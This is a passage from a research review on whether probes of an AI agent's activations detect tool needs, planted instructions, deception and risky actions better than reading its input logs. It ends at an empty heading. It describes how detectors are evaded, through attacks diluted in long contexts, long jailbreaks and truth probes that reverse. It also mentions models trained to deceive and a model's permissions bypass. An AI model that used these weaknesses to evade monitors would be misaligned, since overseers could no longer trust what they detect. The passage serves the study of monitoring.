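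Sutter and colleagues proved that, given injectivity and a few other assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested language models with random weights, which had not learned the task, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. With a complex enough map, the proposed algorithm fitted these models almost perfectly.

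The same problem affects decoders. Suppose someone trains a large decoder to tell from an agent's activations whether a source file contains a security bug. The decoder could learn to rebuild the code and find the bug on its own. Its success would show that the file had reached the model, but not that the model had detected the bug. Using simple decoders reduces this risk, but they can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to settle this trade-off.

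Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". That is a fair inference about the text itself when the full set of activations is available, but the information could well be missing from a single rounded vector taken from a long context.

### The input log holds the same information

Researchers can recompute activations from the logged tokens, and SIPIT shows that the reverse is also possible. The earlier inequality $I(M;h) \le I(M;x)$ becomes an equality when $h$ includes every position and rounding causes no collisions:

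$$I(M;h) = I(M;x)$$

The activations therefore lose nothing about external state that was in the context.

The log is a much more convenient record of what an agent read than stored activations are. For a 10,000-token input, Gemma 3-4B's residual stream takes about 1.7 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, while the tokens fit in 40 kilobytes and can be read without an inversion algorithm. Stored activations could help if the log were lost or didn't match what the model processed, for example because the server had removed old tool results, but saving the exact tokens in the first place would be simpler. The equivalence also matters for privacy, since a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text.

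Any advantage of reading activations must therefore come from showing how the model processed the text. Suppose two models read the same README.md, which contains a command planted by an attacker. One treats the command as an instruction from the user, and the other treats it as part of the document. Their input logs are identical, and an inversion algorithm would recover the same file from either model. The models differ in what they computed from the file, and finding that difference requires tools that do more than recover the words.

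## What probes recover from documents and tool results

The fourth premise of the argument is that our tools can recover what matters from the activations. It should hold best for text currently in the context, since the model has just processed it and a researcher can choose which activations to examine. Researchers have built probes for several properties of an agent's current context, and most of them work well. It is less clear that they work better than reading the context, because many studies compare the probes only with weak readers of the text.

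### Whether the model needs a tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from trivial to nearly impossible without a tool. An easy task was to name the capital of France, and a hard one was to answer a question about an invented entity that no training data could contain. The models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

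The researchers labeled each question by having the model answer it without tools and recording whether it failed. They then trained a linear probe on 900 questions, using activations from every layer at the last input token, before the model had written anything, and tested it on 2,250 others. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for the smallest model to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

The label depends on the model as well as the text, because two models can read the same multiplication problem and only one of them may need a calculator. The text still gives strong hints, since multiplying numbers in the trillions is clearly harder than adding 12 and 7. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to separate easy questions from hard ones, and used each probe to steer Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards or away from tools. At similar settings, the original probe led to 84.8% correct answers with 0.456 calls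 per task, against 82.2% and 0.469 for the difficulty probe. But the difficulty probe had fewer training examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues.

The original probe did outperform the model's own reports. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, steering with the probe gave 90.4% correct answers. Using the probability the model assigned to "No" when asked whether it could manage without tools gave 87.1%.

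The headline scores are somewhat fragile. When Sun and colleagues applied a probe to six question-answering datasets without retraining it, AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) repeated the original test on the same data split and got 0.880 for a probe with 94,720 inputs, compared with the 0.948 that Sun and colleagues had reported for a probe of that size on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The new probe scored 0.9998 on its training questions, a sign of overfitting, and a sparse probe with 151 active inputs reached 0.934 on the test questions.

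### The next tool call

*Beyond the Black Box* used probes to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The probes were right 90.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% for Gemma 3 27B. That is only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% on the same data because most calls are low risk. But the GPT-OSS probe found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which would have been missed by always answering "low".

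These probes read sparse autoencoder features. Probes on the raw activations did better, with a macro-F1 of 0.80 on GPT-OSS compared with 0.70 for the features. Macro-F1 weights the three risk levels equally. The researchers still prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them.

The risk labels come from keywords in tool names: searches count as low risk, and sending email or deleting an account counts as high risk. On a benchmark with different tools, the feature probes matched the labels only 46.6% of the time for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one share-trading example, the GPT-OSS probe assigned an 84% probability of high risk to a call that only looked up account information. Once the agent has written a call, anyone can apply the keyword rule to the tool's name, so the probe could at most give an earlier warning.

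All of this evidence is correlational. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that affects whether the model calls a tool at all. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept pairs in which the first prompt led to a tool call and the second to an ordinary reply. With $x_i^{c}$ and $x_i^{*}$ for the two prompts in pair $i$, they averaged the difference over 300 pairs at the last position in layer 24:

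$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_i \big(h(x_i^{c}) - h(x_i^{*})\big)$$

On 200 new pairs, adding $\mu$ to the activations made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it stopped every call. Gong and colleagues had selected these pairs for a clean contrast, so they also tested $\mu$ in simulated telecom support conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with up to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions. So $\mu$ affects the decision to call a tool in realistic contexts, but the decision also depends on other things.

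### Which earlier result a call depends on

A monitor of external information must identify which piece led to an action. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) examines one version of this problem, using Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. If the agent looks up a customer, receives an ID and uses that ID to fetch an order, the second call depends on the first. These dependencies form a graph of the whole task.

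Sun and Kazakov recorded a link whenever at least four consecutive characters of one tool call's output appeared in a later call's arguments, which gave 286 links among 1,129 pairs of calls. Their linear probe predicted these links from the activations at the end of both calls, with an AUROC of 0.869. A baseline that used only the order of the calls got 0.792, because later calls tend to depend on earlier ones in predictable ways. Adding tool names raised this to 0.823, and a decoder that also used measures of text overlap got 0.830.

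The probe beats that last baseline by a real but small margin of 0.039, and the baseline is weak because it uses only 36 summary features of the text. Someone with the full log could recover every label by applying the researchers' matching rule. The probe therefore shows that the model represents these dependencies, but not that a monitor needs activations to find them.

The probe appears to track which tool calls depend on which, rather than the particular values. When Sun and Kazakov replaced an ID in a tool result with another valid ID, the graph decoded from the activations shifted by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 when they replaced a whole result with an empty one. The ID test was weak, however, because only about 32 of the 120 replacements affected a value that a later call would have used. Patching in activations from another task changed the probe's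 later readings but not the agent's tool call.

### Whether a document has redirected the model

Documents can contain instructions that an attacker has planted, as the probes of Dong and colleagues were built to detect. An earlier method looks for the change that a document causes in the activations. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call the model's departure from the user's request "task drift". They run the model once on the user's request alone, $x_{\text{pri}}$, and once on the request followed by the document, $x$. Both runs use a template $T$ that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The researchers don't wait for the list. They take the last token's activations at layer $\ell$ and subtract:

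$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(T(x_{\text{pri}}))$$

A linear probe then classifies $\Delta_\ell$ as clean or poisoned. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia passages with ordinary tasks inserted, such as trivia questions, and tested it on unseen jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.99 for all six models, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama-3 70B.

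A probe could score this well by detecting a sudden change of topic or the presence of a question. To test this, the researchers compared documents containing an instruction, such as "please answer: what's the capital of France?", with documents that raised the same question in passing and answered it. On Phi-3 3.8B, a probe at layer 7 scored 0.577, close to chance, but one at layer 23 scored 0.997, so the later layers evidently encode the difference between an instruction and a mention.

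They also asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations, which naturally contain many instructions. They used a second detector, a small trained network that measures the distance between the model's states before and after reading. Clean documents had an average distance of 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. The conversations averaged 1.15 when the prompt only identified the text as a conversation, and 0.54 when it strongly warned the model to ignore any instructions inside. The conversations were the same under both prompts, so the detector was responding to how the model treated them.

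The method doesn't establish that a document has redirected the model, because activation distances were similar whether or not the model went on to carry out the planted task. The name "task drift" is therefore slightly misleading, since the detector finds something closer to an instruction that the model has registered. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the activations capture. They also found smaller distances for some long jailbreaks, which an attacker might exploit.

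Dong and colleagues later extended this kind of detection to newer models and to agents' tool results, with somewhat lower scores.

Results depend heavily on which token position is examined. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models reading financial documents, some of which stated a risk. In documents of about 2,000 tokens, features for risk were roughly sixty times as active at the statement of the risk as at the matching position in neutral documents. At the position where the model made its decision, those features did not differ between the two kinds of document, even when the risk had changed the model's behaviour. The influence must have reached the decision through activations that the 24 chosen features didn't cover. Someone monitoring only these features at the decision position would have wrongly concluded that the document had no effect.

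### Predicting behaviour with and without activations

There is good reason to expect activations to reveal more than the text, because they depend on both what the model saw and its weights, and a reader of the log sees only the former. Activations contain no more information about a file than the log does, but they could contain more about what this particular model will do with the file.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary prompts. An investigator model then edits the prompt in various ways and samples new responses to find what causes the behaviour.

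In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function adds `min` to a random number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

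The researchers then asked other models to predict the results of such edits. Each model received the transcript, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Even the edits with little effect were plausible candidates for changing the behaviour, because the investigator had chosen to test them.

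Some predictors had only the text. Others could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. One tool was an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations. Another was a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation vector, and the last was a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

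| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target model either. With other limits on tool calls and token positions, Opus's score with a tool differed from its transcript-only score by only −0.012 to +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also used Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't work.

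The interpretability tools did influence the predictors' answers. In one task, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing the default removed the behaviour. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a 56% chance that this edit would change the behaviour. It lowered its estimate to 32% after the natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, a group that includes xqc. In another case, the descriptions correctly suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorised claim about a piece of code, and the predictor switched from the wrong answer to the right one.

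The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two in only three of 479 cases where the edit mattered. Vaguer clues appeared in 47% of those cases and in 30% of the cases where the edit didn't matter. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction improved AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

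The study also tested whether direct access to its internal state helps a model predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. If Qwen could draw on its internal state, it should have done better, but it did no better than Llama. The result was the same with the roles reversed. The researchers note that Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the same two models on a narrower task, so the question is still open.

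CHIVE tests prediction from reading activations. It excludes activation patching and steering because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. Its prompts are short, at 400 to 8,000 characters, and only about 9% come from datasets with tools or system prompts. Activation tools might find more in a long agent task, but they would also have more to search through.

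The result affects how far these tools can be trusted in practice. Anthropic uses them in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, which have included claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that behaviour in system cards tends to be more sophisticated than in CHIVE and so may be easier to find in activations, but there is usually no way to check.

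### Where internal access helped

The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier auditing games, in which researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor tries to discover it. In one game, the model hid a secret word, and a successful strategy was to read which concepts were active where its reply began and flag any that didn't appear in the context. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differed because training had put something unusual in the activations that wasn't in the prompt, whereas the causes in CHIVE were already in the prompt.

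That explanation poses a problem for the argument about external state. Activations are most useful for finding what the model learned in training, whereas the contents of a file the agent has read are already in the log.

Reading activations has also improved the detection of planted instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues' probe scored 0.996 on their main test set, compared with 0.974 for Prompt Guard and 0.988 for Prompt Shields, two classifiers that read the text. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, the probe scored 0.934, below a proprietary text classifier's 0.959, but retraining the probe on similar data raised its score to 0.989. These are dedicated classifiers from 2024, and the comparison doesn't include a capable general model that reads the document and looks for instructions.

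In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with general language models. Their probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output, such as medical advice, could have serious consequences. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and tool-use requests. The probes performed about as well as monitors built on models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, but monitors built on larger models did better. When false alarms were limited to 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

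GPT-4o also labeled the test sets, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The high-stakes labels therefore came from reading the text, so a probe couldn't score better by detecting something that text readers miss.

The probe's large advantage was that it needed about a millionth of the computation of the language-model monitors, because Llama had already computed the activations while answering the user. A separate monitor has to process the whole conversation again. Sun and colleagues found that their tool-need probe also added little overhead, at less than a millisecond per task.

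Probes take so little compute that a company can run one on every conversation and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger monitor. McKenzie and colleagues tried this by averaging the two monitors' scores for the conversations nearest the middle of the probe's range. With the same amount of compute, the combination did better than either monitor alone. It helped even when the second monitor was a small model that performed worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. The probe also improved after training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more examples it outperformed the large prompted models.

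## Whether a probe's reading stays valid as the context grows

Researchers fit most probes on short prompts, but an agent's context can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens as the scaffold reads back files, tool results and stored notes. Many probes score every token and combine the scores in a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \,(w \cdot h_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, $w$ is the direction the probe learned, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight on that token. A longer context can cause dilution, where the token scores $w \cdot h_j$ are still right but thousands of irrelevant ones outweigh the few high ones. It can also change what $w$ represents, which makes the token scores wrong. Researchers have made much more progress on dilution than on this second problem.

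### How a long input hides a strong signal

Suppose 20 tokens ask for help with a cyberattack and score +10 each, every harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is $(200 - 180)/200 = 0.1$, so the probe catches the request. If the same 20 tokens sit among 100,000, the mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 10 - 99{,}980 \times 1}{100{,}000} \approx -0.998$$

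A completely harmless input would score −1. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the scores of real harmless documents differ by far more than 0.002.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, using softmax weights $\alpha_j \propto \exp(q \cdot h_j)$ with a learned vector $q$. Suppose each attack token gets $e^6 \approx 403$ times the weight of a harmless one. In the 200-token prompt, the attack tokens hold 98% of the weight and the score is 9.8. Among 100,000 tokens, they hold 7.5% and the score falls to −0.18. For any fixed ratio, adding enough harmless tokens will shrink the attack tokens' share of the weight toward zero.

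In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured whether probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash stay valid as the context grows. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on attack requests hidden in long prompts full of code. The harmless prompts they built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

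They tried two main remedies. MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions $v_k$ and adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

where $y_j$ is the activation vector after a small network has transformed it. Harmless tokens can't pull a maximum down, so the signal in the example stays at 10 at any length. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one.

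| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Softmax attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Softmax attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
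| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

MultiMax raises more false alarms on longer inputs because each extra token is another chance for a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million set off the alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Rolling windows make this less likely because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together.

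Training on long inputs also works, but it cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much, largely because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. At modest lengths, averaging can be good enough. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements on answers averaging up to about 1,000 tokens. Taking the maximum worked best in all six conditions, but averaging beat probes that read one fixed position.

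### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Like McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues passed uncertain cases to a language model. When the rolling-window probe's score fell between two thresholds, they used the language model's verdict alone instead of averaging the two scores. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

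This arrangement helps only if the probe is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. In the example above, the averaging probe gives the hidden attack almost the same score as a harmless document, so the attack would never reach the language model. Dilution therefore has to be fixed in the probe first.

The language model can miss a diluted signal too. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers built on language models. Average detection fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When they filled the space by repeating the unsafe passage, it fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In the six classifiers they examined more closely, attention from the token that produces the verdict to the unsafe passage was three to five times lower at the longest length. A probe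 that reads a single token could be affected in the same way, even though it doesn't average across tokens.

### A "factuality" direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning. They started with yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations as the model processed that word. Each question therefore supplied one factual and one non-factual example, regardless of how the model would have answered. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the questions and held out the rest.

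To summarise how well the direction separates right answers from wrong ones, they used a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the regression's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. A negative margin means the non-factual answers score higher overall. The margin is a sum, so a few questions with large differences can make it negative even if the factual answer still scores higher on the others.

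In a warm-up test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the model's scripted replies then gave two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions turned negative. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that the direction might represent the answer the situation calls for, which in ordinary prompts is also the factual one.

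Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this confusion arises. A model learns to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. The true bit and the required answer always match for allies and always differ for rivals, so a probe fitted only on ally cases could be tracking either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that deceived rivals every time, a final-layer probe fitted on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival cases, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the required answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of case scored 1.000 for truth, so the truth could still be read from the activations.

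The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may just have read a copy of it. But the result shows that a reversed reading isn't evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

### Conversations the model never had

Lampinen and colleagues then used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, which gave them a direction that stayed valid on opposite day. They tested this direction on two longer conversations. One was a previously published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The researchers inserted both into Gemma's context as if Gemma had written them, though it had not.

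The margin stayed roughly the same on general facts throughout both conversations but turned negative on questions about the topic under discussion. Gemma's accuracy likewise stayed at 95.0% on general facts after either conversation but fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras. The results on consciousness are harder to interpret because the right answers are more debatable, which is partly why the researchers included chakras.

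A lie detector built on this direction would fail in such a conversation. It is supposed to flag assertions that the model represents as false, but after the chakras conversation the false claims score as factual.

A probe's readings can reverse even when the model didn't write the conversation, because its activations depend on the tokens in its context and not on who wrote them. When Gemma itself took part in a similar conversation about consciousness, the readings reversed in much the same way. A scaffold that reloads an old transcript could therefore shift a probe's reading before the model generates anything in the new session.

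How much the readings shift also depends on framing, however. When the user asked for a story and the scripted reply told one about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings barely moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious moved them more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction tracks the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the speaker changed. A file returned by a tool may be closer to the stories than to the conversations, since it doesn't put claims in the model's own turns, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't test this.

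Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, test the effect of documents more directly. For each statement, they told a model to support it and then to refute it, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They then measured the angle between the differences they got with and without a relevant document in the prompt. Across four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction of the difference more than documents that agreed with it. This is a problem for agents, which often look things up because the model's knowledge is out of date.

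However, the angle may reflect how the model represents supporting and refuting a claim rather than how it represents truth, because relabelling a true statement as false reverses both vectors and leaves the angle unchanged.

Playing a role doesn't always reverse a truth probe's readings. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model fully adopted the identities, but the probe still scored claims that people of the time wrongly believed, such as that the aether transmits light, close to other false claims. The researchers scored standalone statements instead of answers to questions, and most of their prompts described a character instead of showing the model arguing for particular claims over many turns. Either difference might explain why their readings were more stable.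 Model size might also matter, but larger size didn't bring stability in the Gemma 3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change and the largest showed the most.

### What better probes and training data can repair

Better ways of combining token scores fix dilution but not a change of meaning. If the 20 attack tokens in the earlier example scored −10 instead of +10, the highest score anywhere in the input would be −1, the same as for harmless text, so MultiMax and rolling windows would both miss the attack.

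More varied training data can help with both problems. Jayabahu's mixed training worked because it included cases where truth and the required answer differ. But Lampinen and colleagues also included such cases, and their direction still reversed in conversations unlike opposite day. Developers would need labelled examples from the kinds of context where the probe fails. Jayabahu points out that they may have none for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

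Another option is to refit the probe for each new context, since the activations often still contain the information. Jayabahu applied a direction that worked when the prompt stated the secret bit to a version where the model had to infer it. The direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes fitted to that version reached 1.000. But refitting can also create apparent changes. Across 14 variants of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival cases, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Lampinen and colleagues used a fixed direction throughout each conversation, so refitting can't explain the reversals they found.

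The rolling-window probe that Google built for Gemini missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 8.6% of short ones. It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from a change of meaning. Multi-turn attacks are harder for text readers too, and the training data contained only 41 of them. The harmful intent may also be spread too widely for a ten-token window to catch. Kramár and colleagues didn't test which of these explanations was right.

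One safeguard is to test the probe during a task on questions with known answers, but the questions would have to be about whatever the agent is currently working on, where known answers are hardest to get. General facts would be the easiest to use, but in the chakras conversation the probe would have passed a test on them while its readings on chakras were reversed.

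## Whether the model acts on what can be read from its activations

Even when a probe correctly identifies what a model has read, we can't necessarily predict what the model will do, because it may not use that information. For example, an agent might read that a file is locked and still try to move it, even though a probe can recover from its activations that the file is locked.

A probe can be perfectly accurate even if patching along its direction has almost no effect. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, $h_1 = z + n$ and $h_2 = n/10$, where $z$ is 1 if the file is locked and −1 if it isn't, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The network's action depends only on $h_1$. A probe that computes $h_1 - 10h_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, because the noise cancels. But its direction, $(1, -10)$, lies mostly along $h_2$, which contains only noise. If two runs have the same noise but the file is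 locked in only one of them, they differ by 2 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$. Patching only the part of this difference that lies along the probe's direction changes $h_1$ by $2/101$, about 1% of the real difference.

### What evidence of use looks like

To test whether a model uses the information that can be read from its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Elazar and colleagues' method, which is to find the direction that a probe reads, remove it and measure the change in the model's performance. Other researchers use patching, or steer the model by adding a vector to its activations.

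Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, is a clear positive example. A probe can recover the state of the board from its activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that researchers can edit the activations so that one square changes in the board the probe recovers, without changing the list of moves in the input. The network's predictions then shift towards moves that are legal on the edited board.

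For agents, the tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B comes closest to this standard. In early layers, whether the prompt said "write" or "discuss" affected the decision through the activations at the verb. By layer 24, copying the activations at the last position alone restored the tool call on every test prompt. The vector came from coding prompts, but after the researchers adjusted its length, it also switched tool calls on and off for web searches, database queries and emails. A random vector of the same length changed none of these decisions.

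Random vectors are a useful control because any strong edit can disrupt a model. Gong and colleagues subtracted a stronger version of their vector on requests that only implied a need for tools. This stopped every tool call, but a random vector of the same strength also stopped 16.2% of them. An edit can also affect more than its target. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the activations distinguished compliance with the user from agreement about facts, but adding a single vector could not change one without changing the other. Steering may also produce activations that no prompt can, as *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues, which makes it weaker evidence about how a model handles ordinary text.

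### An agent that has to track file locks

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests whether a changing fact can be decoded from an agent's activations and whether the agent uses it, in a task where the correct action depends on that fact. The agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It must archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

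The first message lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file changed but not its new state. If the agent last read "beta.log: locked" and has since seen one flip of beta.log, the file is now unlocked. After two flips it is locked again. The agent can use a turn to check a file, but it never needs to, because all observations and commands stay in its context.

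The main measure was the violation rate, the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% when it had to answer with a command immediately and 1.4–2.3% when it could reason first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% and 3.4–4.8%. The lower rates varied only slightly with how much earlier reasoning the scaffold kept in the context. With all earlier reasoning deleted, Qwen3-8B's rate was 1.9%. Keeping earlier reasoning helped more in episodes of sixteen turns, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

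Earlier notes can mislead an agent when the facts change. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 cases per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file had become locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in the context and in 10 when they weren't. With both notes and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the file's lock status had also changed earlier, and the agent wrongly reasoned that the file was unlocked. Numbering the announcements halved these errors in a rerun, from 26 to 13. Qwen3.5-9B made the mistake in 17 cases without new reasoning and in one with it.

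Mouseli and Moayedi then gave the agent reasoning that contradicted its history. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had the reasoning it wrote for the locked version, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning it wrote for the unlocked version. Qwen3.5-9B went from zero to 41 of 104 pairs. When they kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

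The swapped reasoning also redirected Qwen3-8B when the file's lock had flipped once since the start, but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in that case. Where the swap redirected the agent, the agent's context still contained the correct information about the lock, so a monitor that read this information from the activations would have mispredicted the action.

### Probes compared with reading the history

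To see how well activations reveal the current locks, Mouseli and Moayedi trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. They compared the probes with three methods that use only the text. In balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing, the averages over the four files were:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.79 |
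| Text classifier based on weighted word counts | 0.77 |
| Last lock value written for the file | 0.76 |
| Program that replays the history | 1.00 |

The difference between the probe and the text classifier was within the margin of error. The probes scored 0.92–0.96 immediately after the history stated that a file was locked, but 0.55–0.70 five turns later.

The replay program shows that the current lock can always be derived from the history, but this takes some work, which the model may not have done by the end of the prompt. In that case, a simple probe couldn't have read the current lock from the activations. The model's answers support this explanation. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B directly whether each file was locked, with reasoning turned off. AUROC was 0.99 for files whose lock hadn't flipped since the history last stated it, but 0.28 for files whose stated value was out of date,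 so the model tended to give the old value. Letting it reason first raised the second score to 0.77.

### Why knowing the locks did not ensure a safe move

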